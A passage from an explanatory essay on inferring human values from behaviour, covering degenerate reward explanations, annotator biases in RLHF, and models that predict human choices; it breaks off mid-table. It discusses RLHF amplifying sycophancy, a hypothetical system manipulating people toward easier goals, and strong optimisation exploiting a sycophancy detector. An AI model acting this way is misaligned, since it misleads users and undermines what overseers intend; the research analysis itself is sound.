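Suppose the shortest program for a person's real planner and reward function is a million bits long. Running that program gives the person's policy. A slightly longer program could run it, treat the result as a fixed habit and set every reward to zero, which would mean the person wants nothing. If the extra instructions take 100 bits, the shortest program for this explanation is at most 1,000,100 bits long, and it could be much shorter if there is a shorter way to produce the same behaviour. The same reasoning applies to the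 explanation that the person is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what they do, and to the explanation that they are anti-rational and want only to avoid doing it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these explanations degenerate.

Reversing the person's goals also barely changes the program's length. A programmer can replace "take the highest" with "take the lowest" and put a minus sign in front of every reward. The behaviour stays the same, but a system that served the inferred goals would now do the opposite of what the person wants.

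Both results are proved only for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing a sign. Some condition like this is unavoidable, because in a language where the single character 0 stood for the right planner and reward function and everything else took pages, choosing the simplest explanation would give the right answer immediately. Switching from one language to another changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be made as large as one likes by choosing the languages. Ordinary programming languages seem to meet the condition, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so Armstrong and Mindermann describe the general claims as semi-formal.

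Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the explanation people would accept as reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable account of someone has to include the size of each bias in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of those people would have to include the size of that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple route from behaviour to goals without finding one.

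The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A reasonable account of a person and the person's behaviour are both complex, and the question is whether the account takes more bits than the behaviour alone. If people act by pursuing goals imperfectly, the shortest program for their behaviour might represent those goals and imperfections. The degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer than the right one, because they would have to contain it.

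A slightly longer explanation can also be much less likely. A standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. If the right explanation happened to be the shortest by ten bits, the rule would strongly favour it. So Armstrong and Mindermann have shown that nobody can rely on simplicity, but not that it always picks the wrong answer. The reversed goals are the best evidence for their view, because whether the person's goals or their opposites are a few bits shorter depends on how a language happens to write "highest" and "lowest", which has nothing to do with the person.

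Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the degenerate explanations. Requiring only the reward function to be simple favours the explanation that the person wants nothing, because that reward function is as simple as possible. If the planner and the reward function had to be about equally complex, the learner could still use one degenerate explanation for half of the person's life and another for the rest.

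### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

People do work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share premises that we didn't get from observing behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. In a later essay, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong defines them as assumptions that can distinguish between two combinations of planner and reward function that produce the same policy. One such assumption is that people are not trying to fail, which rules out the anti-rational coffee-lover. Armstrong's own example is that the regret people express is accurate. Under this assumption, if someone eats dessert and then says they wish they hadn't, eating it was a mistake.

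Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because answering a question is also behaviour. An anti-rational coffee-lover would say "I love tea" as reliably as they would drink tea. To use the answer, the learner has to assume that people tell the truth about themselves, but *Normative assumptions* points out that people sometimes lie, mislead or leave things out.

Looking inside a person's head wouldn't be enough either. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and think he is unlikely to hold those two cards. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. These goals are opposites, but calling is rational in both cases, given what she believes.

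If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. But this works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that, and a brain has no such labels. In practice we would watch how Alice plays when she knows what Bob is holding, which would usually answer both questions. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that we already make many normative assumptions when we interpret other people's behaviour this way.

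The missing assumptions matter more when a system can influence people. If manipulative adverts lead someone to buy a product, a system that assumes people are rational will conclude that they like it. Suppose that a person left alone would score 60 by their own goals. A system could instead push them into pursuing something easier, which would score 100 by the new goal and 59.8 by the old one. If the system gives a 1% chance to the view that people want whatever they can be made to pursue, pushing has an expected score of

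0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 59.8 = 60.2

This is more than 60, so a system that maximises the expected score will push, even though it assigns a 99% probability to this leaving the person slightly worse off.

### Why better predictions don't reveal mistakes

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had made a related argument in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his "easy" problem, the learner has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any series of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought the general problem was far from solved, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

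Developers usually improve a model by making it predict the data better. But a model that predicted a person's behaviour perfectly would also reproduce the person's mistakes. Building a system that does better than the person requires a way to separate the mistakes from the behaviour worth keeping, which better prediction doesn't provide. This is why Christiano calls the model of people's errors "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

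The chess models described earlier outplayed the weak players they imitated, but this doesn't show that a learner can work out goals and biases from behaviour alone. Lowering the temperature amounts to assuming that rare moves are mistakes. Accurate prediction alone couldn't have shown whether that assumption was right, but the researchers could check it because chess games have winners.

Christiano doubts that anyone can write down the right error model for people in general. He expects that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals would be about as hard as describing their behaviour completely. Asking what the brain optimises might yield an answer such as reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by a person's values. He also thinks cognitive science may show that the question was badly defined, because there may be no rational self underneath the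 errors.

He makes an exception for narrow tasks, where people behave fairly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. A system can learn to drive this way, but he doubts that it could learn to design a city or run a company. Much of what inverse reinforcement learning has achieved, including the Lunar Lander result, has been on narrow tasks.

### Learning the planner from examples

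*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests how well a learner can infer people's goals and biases with a few added assumptions. In one example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later. One that assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. A system trying to help could then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

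Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner instead of choosing a bias in advance. The network's structure imitates the steps of a planning calculation, and it outputs a policy when given a map and a set of rewards. The researchers can train the network until its policy matches what people do. They can also hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until the policy matches, which gives an estimate of what someone wants.

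The researchers assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, since a person could consistently act against their own goals, so they tested two additional assumptions separately. In the first version, they assumed that some goals were known. The learner was given the person's goals in 7,000 tasks, from which it learned how the person plans, and it then inferred the goals in another 1,000. In the second, the learner was given no goals for any of the 8,000 tasks, and the researchers assumed that people are close to rational. They built in this assumption by first training the learner to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusting its model of the person's planning and its estimates of the goals together.

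The people were simulated, and moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. There were twelve kinds. Some were optimal, some discounted hyperbolically, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some were too confident or not confident enough about where their moves would take them. Each kind came with and without random noise. Shah and colleagues then planned optimally with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward this collected:

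| What the learner did | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people are optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Started near rationality and then adjusted | 86.4% |
| Adjusted without starting near rationality | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The learner without the starting assumption inferred almost useless rewards, yet it was the best at predicting what people would do when the researchers moved the walls. For optimal people, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the learner that started near rationality. A developer who judged the learners by their predictions would therefore have chosen the one that was worst at inferring people's goals.

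Learning the planner helped most with people who discounted hyperbolically and also made random errors. When these people didn't foresee their own lapses, the learner with known goals reached 98.5%, against 77.3% for the one that assumed noisy rationality. Shah and colleagues also tried an exact planning calculation that assumed people were optimal. For all six kinds of people without random noise, it beat both learned planners, with scores from 87.5% to 98.9%, because the neural network's imprecision did more damage than the wrong assumption about people. With noise, the exact calculation could fail badly, and it scored only 9% for people who were optimal apart from the noise.

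These biases may have been too mild to test the idea properly. Shah and colleagues suggest that a learner can often succeed by assuming the person acts optimally, as long as the person eventually reaches the best square, because the learner can then go there too. Real biases can stop people from ever reaching what they want. Assuming one planner for all tasks is also a strong assumption, as the researchers accept, because people's biases may differ between kinds of task. They conclude that developers will need a compromise between learning everything from data and building in known biases.

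A learner that knows a person's bias can also infer goals that rational behaviour would hide, as with the merging drivers. In another example from *Human irrationality*, a person stands near a hole with a reward on either side, and only an optimist risks heading for the larger one. A learner that didn't know about the optimism could explain that choice by assuming the person doesn't mind falling in.

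### People who are still finding out what they like

Another possible assumption is that people improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers someone who is still discovering which films they enjoy, while a recommendation system records their choices but not how much they enjoy them. The paper compares a weak assumption about this person with a strong one.

The weak assumption is that the person's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. They may choose badly at first, but in the long run they do almost as well as if they had always picked the best option. The system can then simply assume that the person's favourite is whatever they chose last time. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the system's total regret will exceed the person's own by at most 1, however long this goes on.

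But the system can't learn how the person feels about anything else. Suppose they choose tea every day. Perhaps tea is worth 1 and coffee 0, or each is worth ½. The person has no regret in either case, so they satisfy the assumption without giving the system any evidence about which is true. If the café runs out of tea, the system won't know how much the person would value coffee instead. The paper proves that no method can solve this, because for any method there is some person about whom its errors keep adding up at a constant rate.

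The strong assumption is that the person chooses by noisy rationality with a known β, and that their own estimates of the rewards gradually become correct. Now the less popular choices are informative. The system works out the reward *R*(*a*) of each option from *P*(*a*), the share of the time that the person has chosen it:

*R*(*a*) = (1/β) · [ln *P*(*a*) − average of ln *P* over all options]

This sets the average reward to zero, since only differences between rewards matter. If someone has chosen thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and documentaries 10%, and β is 1, the estimates are about 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. The paper proves that the average error of such estimates shrinks over time if the person learns fast enough. The guarantee is weaker when the person hardly ever chooses some options. The paper leaves open whether similar guarantees hold for another measure of error, based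 on how well the estimates reproduce the person's choice probabilities.

Even the weak assumption rules out the anti-rational coffee-lover, whose regret never shrinks. It doesn't rule out the person who wants nothing, but serving that person tea does no harm, so the assumption removes the danger in the tea example. However, it does this by excluding people who keep making the same mistake. Someone who eats dessert every night for years, and would be better off by their own standards without it, doesn't satisfy the assumption, and the system will keep serving them dessert.

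### How far agreement about mistakes goes

If people share the necessary premises, developers might be able to collect them with little effort. Most people agree that people prefer not to be in pain, and that a driver who brakes too late was not trying to crash. Premises like these rule out the reversed goals and are enough to interpret behaviour in many narrow tasks.

People agree less in the cases where a learner most needs help. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite the disagreement over the Allais choices, where some people changed their minds after hearing an argument. Small changes, such as the order of survey questions, can also alter how people assess their own values. If a learner takes its premises from people's judgements, those premises will therefore depend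 on who is asked and how.

People also tend to agree on what is a mistake without knowing how large it is. Nearly everyone would accept that the digits of a social security number shouldn't affect what someone offers for wine, but hardly anyone could say how much they changed a particular offer. Once someone supplies the premise that the digits are irrelevant, an experiment can measure the mistake by giving people different digits at random and comparing their offers. Researchers could similarly measure the effect of temptation by having some people order dessert a week ahead and others at the table. But the experiment would show only that the two groups order differently. Someone would still have to decide which group was making the mistake, and people agree much less about that.

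## How do biased judgements affect language models trained on human preferences?

Developers who train language models on human preferences usually don't decide which choices are mistakes. They treat every choice by an annotator, a person who compares outputs, as evidence about a single reward function, and rely on the logistic choice formula to account for errors. A slight but consistent bias in those choices can then become a very strong one in the finished model.

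### From a small lean to a large one

To fit a reward model, developers take pairs of responses that annotators have compared and adjust the scores it gives them to reduce the average of

loss = −ln(probability that the logistic formula gives to the annotator's choice)

Each adjustment raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, and the adjustment is largest when the model had scored the rejected response much higher. With enough data, the difference between two responses' scores approaches the logarithm of the odds that annotators choose the first over the second, provided some set of scores can fit all their choices.

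Suppose a user thinks that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and asks a language model whether this is true. The model can agree or correct the user, and annotators prefer the agreeing response 55% of the time. The reward model will score agreement higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Developers then train the language model to maximise

average reward − (1/*s*) · KL divergence from the starting model

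where *s* sets how strongly they optimise. The second term stops the model from changing too much. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(*s* · reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the starting model agrees with the user 30% of the time, the trained model will do so at these rates:

| Strength of optimisation (*s*) | Share of responses that agree with the user |
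|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 30 | 99% |

A model that perfectly imitated the annotators' choices would pick the agreeing response 55% of the time. Strong optimisation on the same choices makes the model pick it almost every time. Lowering the temperature had a similar effect on the chess models, but here the majority is wrong.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes at the expense of accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when optimisation increases it:

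change in agreement rate = *p* · (1 − *p*) · (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *Z*

Here *p* is the starting model's agreement rate, *M*₁ is the average of exp(*s* · reward) over its agreeing responses, *M*₀ is the same average over its corrections, and *Z* is the average over all its responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when *M*₁ is larger than *M*₀. If the starting model never endorses a particular mistake, *p* is zero and the agreement rate stays at zero.

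When optimisation is weak, the condition is simply that agreeing responses have a higher average reward than corrections, but when it is strong, a few responses with extreme scores can decide the outcome. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 1% score 5, perhaps because they are charming. At *s* = 0.5, agreement falls from 30% to 22%. At *s* = 2, it rises to 93% because the model has learned to produce the charming responses. A developer who tested only *s* = 0.5 would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

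### When the labels don't predict the result

Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to the annotators. They average the log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing response over every pair of an agreeing response and a correction. If some reward function fits all the choices, this average equals the gap in average reward between agreeing responses and corrections, so its sign shows whether weak optimisation will push the model towards agreement or correction.

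Counting how often agreement wins can give the wrong answer. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses each have a 60% chance of beating a correction, and the other 10% are so absurd that they each have only a 1% chance. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, at about −0.09, because the absurd responses' very low odds outweigh the small advantage of the rest.

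The average log-odds can also mislead if the annotators' choices don't fit the formula. In a counterexample from the paper, *a* and *b* are agreeing responses and *c* and *d* are corrections. Annotators choose *b* over *d* 98% of the time, *d* over *c* 94% of the time and *c* over *b* 64% of the time. These choices are circular, so no set of scores can fit them exactly. The average log-odds favours agreement by 0.32, mainly because of the 98%. But the reward model must fit all the pairs at once, and its best fit scores agreeing responses 0.07 lower than corrections on average, so weak optimisation would make the language model agree less.

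This reversal can't happen if the lean is large compared with the reward model's errors. For example, if all the relevant probabilities are between 10% and 90% and the reward model is wrong by two percentage points on average, a lean above 0.22 guarantees a reward gap in the same direction. The 55% majority in the muscle example gives a lean of 0.20, slightly too small for this guarantee.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the one the model gave. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had another language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the final one more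 sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and more accurate on the others.

This supports the proposed mechanism but also means that reward models favoured the correction on most prompts. The reward models were small, and the researchers produced the two sets of responses by instructing a model either to support the user or to be accurate. They acknowledge that some of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging tone.

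Annotators might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. If the second reason is common, the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it. They also derive a correction that subtracts just enough reward from agreeing responses to keep the agreement rate where it started. In the muscle example, that amount is 0.2. The correction requires a reliable way to detect when a response endorses a false belief, and a model under strong optimisation may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

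### Amplified biases in moral choices

Most moral questions have no agreed answers to check a model against, but researchers can compare its answers with people's. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder did this in a 2025 paper, using 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the participants, which means that they more often endorsed doing nothing when acting would break a moral rule but produce a better outcome overall. The models were also more altruistic than the participants in dilemmas between self-interest and the common good.

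Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. A model with this bias might answer "no" both to "Should I report my colleague?" and to "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" Cheung and colleagues replicated the omission bias and the "no" bias with everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. All the models predate mid-2025, so current ones may behave differently.

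The researchers compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that it was the likely source of both biases. Fine-tuning could have produced the omission bias by amplifying a slight preference among annotators for cautious advice. The "no" bias is harder to explain as an exaggerated human tendency, because the human participants didn't share it. Fine-tuning can also make a model less human-like in other ways. Comparing models before and after fine-tuning doesn't show whether the demonstrations, the preference comparisons or the developers' guidelines caused the change.

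### Regret instead of summed reward

Even careful annotators may not compare two recordings of a system at work by adding up the reward in each and preferring the higher total, as developers usually assume. In 2022 W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge by regret, or how far the system fell short of the best it could have done. Their version of the logistic formula replaces the difference in reward with the difference in regret, so it predicts that people are more likely to choose the recording with less regret.

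Suppose a car earns 10 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 point for each step. In recording A, the car starts one step away, drives in the wrong direction, turns round and arrives on its third step. It scores 7, but driving straight there would have scored 9, so its regret, the points lost through mistakes, is 2. In recording B, the car starts eight steps away and drives three steps in the right direction before the recording ends. It scores −3, but its regret is 0 because it made no mistakes. Someone who judges by regret will tend to prefer B. A learning algorithm that assumes this person compared total scores will then assign more value to three steps of ordinary driving than to arriving.

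Knox and colleagues proved that an unlimited number of choices based on regret is enough to recover a reward function equivalent to the true one, but that in several settings the same number of choices based on summed reward is not. They also found that regret predicted real people's preferences better than summed reward did, and that reward functions learned by assuming people choose based on regret led to behaviour closer to what people wanted.

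The distinction between regret and reward disappears when annotators compare two complete answers to the same prompt and nothing follows them. The best possible answer is the same for both, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. The distinction matters when annotators judge unfinished work, such as the first ten steps of an AI agent's attempt to repair a program. An agent that started with a nearly working program and wasted its time could have a higher total reward than one that started with a broken program and made excellent progress.

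### Beliefs about what the system can do

Regret compares a decision with the best behaviour that could follow it, but the system may not be capable of that behaviour. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If an annotator prefers it because they expect perfect driving, and the trained car is slightly clumsy, the car may go over the edge. The paper therefore replaces the best possible behaviour in the regret formula with the behaviour the annotator expects from the system.

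On this account, the ideal belief is the one that leads annotators to make the choices that train the best system. Dandekar and colleagues tested this with simulated annotators and a simulated agent that had to reach a goal on a small grid without falling off a cliff. The agent took a random action some of the time, and the researchers varied how often the annotators expected this.

| How often the agent acts at random | Average return if annotators expect no random actions | Average return if annotators expect the true rate |
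|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs about the agent's limits improved the result when the agent was very clumsy, but made it worse at 10% clumsiness. The evidence that annotators should always know a system's limits is therefore mixed, even in a simulation designed to test the idea.

The evidence that beliefs affect choices comes from an experiment in which human participants compared 15 pairs of driving videos. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. The group that saw the crash chose the cautious drive more often than the group that saw good driving (*p* = 0.015). The effect was small. If one participant is picked at random from each of these two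 groups, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have made the more cautious choices. Neither group differed significantly from the one that watched nothing.

The analysis covered 46 people per group out of 259 recruited, and only the answers they said they were extremely confident in. The crash video may also have made people more cautious about driving in general. To check, Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn, and those who had seen the crash answered less favourably. This shows that the video changed their opinion of the car, but doesn't rule out that it also changed their attitude to risk.

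They recommend showing annotators representative examples of what the system can currently do. They warn that a developer could use the same method to manipulate annotators by hiding the system's failures.

### Differences that annotators overlook

Annotators can also choose badly because they don't notice what matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by letting β vary from one comparison to the next:

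log-odds of choosing A = default lean + β for this pair · (true value of A − true value of B)

The default lean covers habits such as preferring the first response or the more familiar format. The true value is what the annotator would conclude after considering everything relevant. An even split between two responses can mean that they are about equally good, or that one is much better and hardly anyone has noticed. If a treatment plan contains a dangerous dose in its fourth paragraph, annotators may split 52 to 48 between it and the alternative, and an ordinary reward model will learn to penalise the mistake only slightly.

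Varying attention can reverse a ranking even when most annotators judge each pair correctly. In an example based on numbers from Xing, answers A, B and C to a medical question are truly worth 2, 1 and 0. The flaw in C is obvious next to B but easy to miss next to A.

| Pair | True difference | Share of annotators who choose the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 60% |
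| B and C | 1 | 88% |

If developers collect the same number of comparisons for each pair of answers, the fitted reward model ranks the answers by their total share of wins. A gets 60 + 60 = 120, and B gets 40 + 88 = 128. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most annotators prefer A to B.

Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't separate people's values from the effects of attention and habit, because many combinations of the three fit the same data. The parameter β measures how consistently people choose the response they value more. Even when β is known and people have no default preference for either response, halving β roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to find out which of two similar responses is better.

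Xing looked for signs of this in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two language models' answers. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, the data contained 15,001 votes on 32 models. Even the best-fitting set of scores, with one score per model, left 4.2% of the variation in log-odds between pairs unexplained, compared with an average of 2.5% expected from chance alone (*p* = 0.008). This misfit is small, and the result weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. The votes also came from different people and covered different prompts, which could cause the same pattern without any lapse of attention.

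Attention is easier to observe in simpler tasks. In an older experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Some responded six times as strongly as others to the same difference between the bars. Participants took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times therefore gave information about the size of the difference that a single choice didn't. Annotation platforms could easily record response times, though someone who overlooks a dangerous dose may also decide quickly.

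### When no single reward function fits

Pooled preferences can be circular even if every annotator is attentive and consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three responses, best first, as 1, 2, 3; 2, 3, 1; and 3, 1, 2. Two of the three annotators prefer response 1 to response 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. This is Condorcet's paradox. Under the logistic formula, each of these majorities requires a reward difference of ln 2, so response 1 would have to score 3 · ln 2 higher than itself, which is impossible.

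Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that what a reward model can represent affects whether it encounters this problem. A reward model first turns each response into a list of numbers, its representation, and then computes a score from them. If two responses have the same representation, they must get the same score. The paper splits the reward model's loss, beyond the minimum that random choice makes unavoidable, into two parts:

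excess loss = loss from treating different responses as the same + loss from choices that no single reward function can explain

A richer representation reduces the first part of the loss but tends to increase the second, because it reveals more of the circles. In the example, a representation that can't distinguish responses 1 and 3 hides the circle. The pooled choices are then split evenly between that pair and response 2. Equal scores fit this split perfectly, so all the loss is in the first part. A representation that distinguishes all three responses eliminates the first part, but the best scores are still equal, so the second part grows by the same amount.

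Dong and colleagues conclude that a representation can be too rich as well as too poor. In tests on synthetic data and on people's preferences about jokes and sushi, among others, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. But a reward model could give extra features no weight, so with unlimited data and an unrestricted fit, adding them can't increase the lowest achievable loss. The intermediate optimum presumably reflects restrictions on the reward functions or imperfect fitting, both of which also occur in real systems. It is safer to conclude that a larger reward model won't resolve a disagreement between annotators, because although it may describe each side's favourite response more accurately, it still has to rank one above the other.

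### Giving less weight to choices that look biased

If biased choices can be identified, developers can reduce their influence. Horter and colleagues had a language model act as a judge and estimate the probability *D* that an annotator's choice reflected a cognitive bias. They then set β separately for each choice:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k* · (θ − *D*)))

The threshold θ is the probability at which β falls to one half, and *k* sets how sharply β falls. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and *k* was 30, so a choice with *D* = 0.3 had a β of 0.95 and one with *D* = 0.5 had a β of 0.05.

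Lowering β only for suspect choices can let the minority answer win, whereas lowering it equally for every choice would leave the majority ahead. Suppose three annotators pick a biased answer, each with *D* = 0.5, and one picks a sound answer with *D* = 0.3. With β = 1 for all four, the reward model scores the biased answer higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. With separate values of β, it scores the sound answer higher by about 2.6.

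The main experiment used roughly 29,000 test questions covering 29 cognitive biases. For each question, the researchers paired the least biased answer, which they treated as sound, with the most biased one. They generated the preference labels artificially rather than collecting them from people, with three labels favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the sound answer. They then fitted a reward model to these labels and used it to train Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023. Before this training, the model chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time. Training with β lowered for suspect choices raised this to 67.6%. Ordinary training reduced it to about 1.8%, even though 25% of the labels favoured the sound answer, so the model became more biased than the labels it was trained on.

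The researchers repeated the experiment with other mixtures of labels:

| Biased labels for each sound label | Sound answers after ordinary training | Sound answers with β adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Neither other fixed values of β nor random ones did better than β = 1. A second model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0%. The adjusted training did not significantly change the first model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On a smaller set of 205 questions, the method again did far better than ordinary training. Its advantage over the untrained model was not statistically significant, but the test had only 21 questions.

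Accuracy depended on the judge assessing the annotator's choice as well as the question. On the smaller set, a version that used only how likely a question was to provoke bias had an accuracy of 9.4%, about the same as ordinary training. That version gives less weight to everyone who answers a tricky question, including those who get it right, whose choices are the most useful.

The results behind the 67.6% average varied sharply with the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, adjusting β improved the result by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four where its accuracy was close to chance, the improvement was at most one point. The judge's performance also depended partly on known answers, because Horter and colleagues checked it on 20 labelled examples of each bias, reversed its verdicts where it was consistently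 wrong, and chose *k* and θ by testing which values best separated sound answers from biased ones.

The method also needs some annotators to choose well. If they all fall for the same bias, lowering β makes the reward model learn less from their mistakes, but it still has no correct choices to learn from. In the asthma example, 27 medics in 100 treated the right casualty first, so a good judge would have some correct choices to use.

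The judge's task is less clear when people disagree about the right answer. For the thief and the bystander, a judge that labels one choice as biased is making a normative assumption, which developers could easily mistake for a measurement of error. Horter and colleagues recognise the risk of paternalism, but defend the method by saying that they apply it only to errors psychologists have studied for decades. This is a reasonable defence of correcting the gambler's fallacy, but it doesn't cover most of what annotators judge. The judge may also have its own biases. If it shares the omission bias that Cheung and colleagues found, it could treat annotators who favour action as biased.

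### Training annotators to fit the formula

The opposite remedy is to leave the formula alone and change how people choose. Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), aiming to change how people turn their goals into choices without changing the goals. In one study, they showed participants the quantities a formula uses, such as the summed reward or the regret of each recording. In another, they trained people to judge by one of these quantities. In a third, they changed only the wording of the question. All three interventions had statistically significant effects on how closely people's choices matched the intended formula.

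Showing people the quantities is mainly useful for demonstrating that their choices can change, because a developer who could calculate someone's true regret would already know the reward function. Training annotators and rewording the questions are more practical. A developer could teach annotators to judge by regret in a game where the rewards are known, then ask them to apply the same standard to tasks where the rewards are unknown. The skill might not transfer from a game to comparing medical advice.

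This approach is best at correcting misunderstandings about what to judge. An annotator who learns to ignore a lucky starting position will label an agent's unfinished work more usefully. The same training wouldn't help them notice a dangerous dose in the fourth paragraph, and it wouldn't settle a disagreement between annotators who want different things.

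## How well can AI models predict what people actually do?

Researchers can record a large number of people's choices and train a neural network to predict them, without assuming that anyone is rational or that their choices follow a set formula. If the network is accurate enough, it could perhaps replace noisy rationality as the model of human behaviour that an AI learner uses.

### Ten thousand gambles

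Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, tried this with gambles. They collected people's choices on 9,831 pairs, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset, and trained networks under different constraints. The most constrained network had to follow expected utility, but could learn any curve for the value of money. It used the noisy-rationality rule to turn those values into choice probabilities. The researchers then checked how often four of the models predicted the majority's choice on problems outside their training data:

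| Model | What it can learn | Majority choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any curve for the value of money | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Also any distortion of probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two curves of each kind, mixed according to both gambles | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Anything | 84.81% |

The unconstrained network beat prospect theory by about 2.5 percentage points, and prospect theory beat expected utility by less than one. Fewer than half of the choices in the 19-country replication fitted expected utility, but Kahneman and Tversky designed those questions to expose its failures. Peterson and colleagues covered a much wider range of gambles. Across that range, noisy rationality with a flexible value curve usually predicts which option most people will take.

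Most of the network's advantage came from letting the value of a payoff depend on the payoffs in the other gamble, which Peterson and colleagues found markedly improved predictions. Under noisy rationality, a gamble has the same reward whatever the alternative is. So a learner that gives each option one fixed reward can't correct all its errors by adjusting the amount of noise.

The networks also needed a lot of data to predict better than theories written by people. When the researchers trained them on only as many problems as earlier experiments had used, the theories predicted better. The gain over theory was also small for individuals. After the researchers adjusted the mixture model to each participant, its typical error was about 24 percentage points, against 25 for a standard version of prospect theory.

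### Centaur

Gambles are only a small part of human behaviour. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) covers more of it, using 160 psychological experiments that include tests of memory, learning and planning. The researchers transcribed the experiments into text to create Psych-101, a dataset of about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on this dataset and called the result Centaur. Given the instructions and everything that has happened in a participant's session so far, Centaur predicts the next response.

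The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored each model by the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the participant's actual response, so lower scores are better. A coin toss between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, which is equivalent to giving the actual response a probability of 64% every time. Llama without fine-tuning scored 0.58 (equivalent to 56%), and a set of specialised psychological models scored 0.56 (57%). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

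Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on tasks that were missing from its training data. Converted into probabilities in the same way, the scores were:

| New task | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
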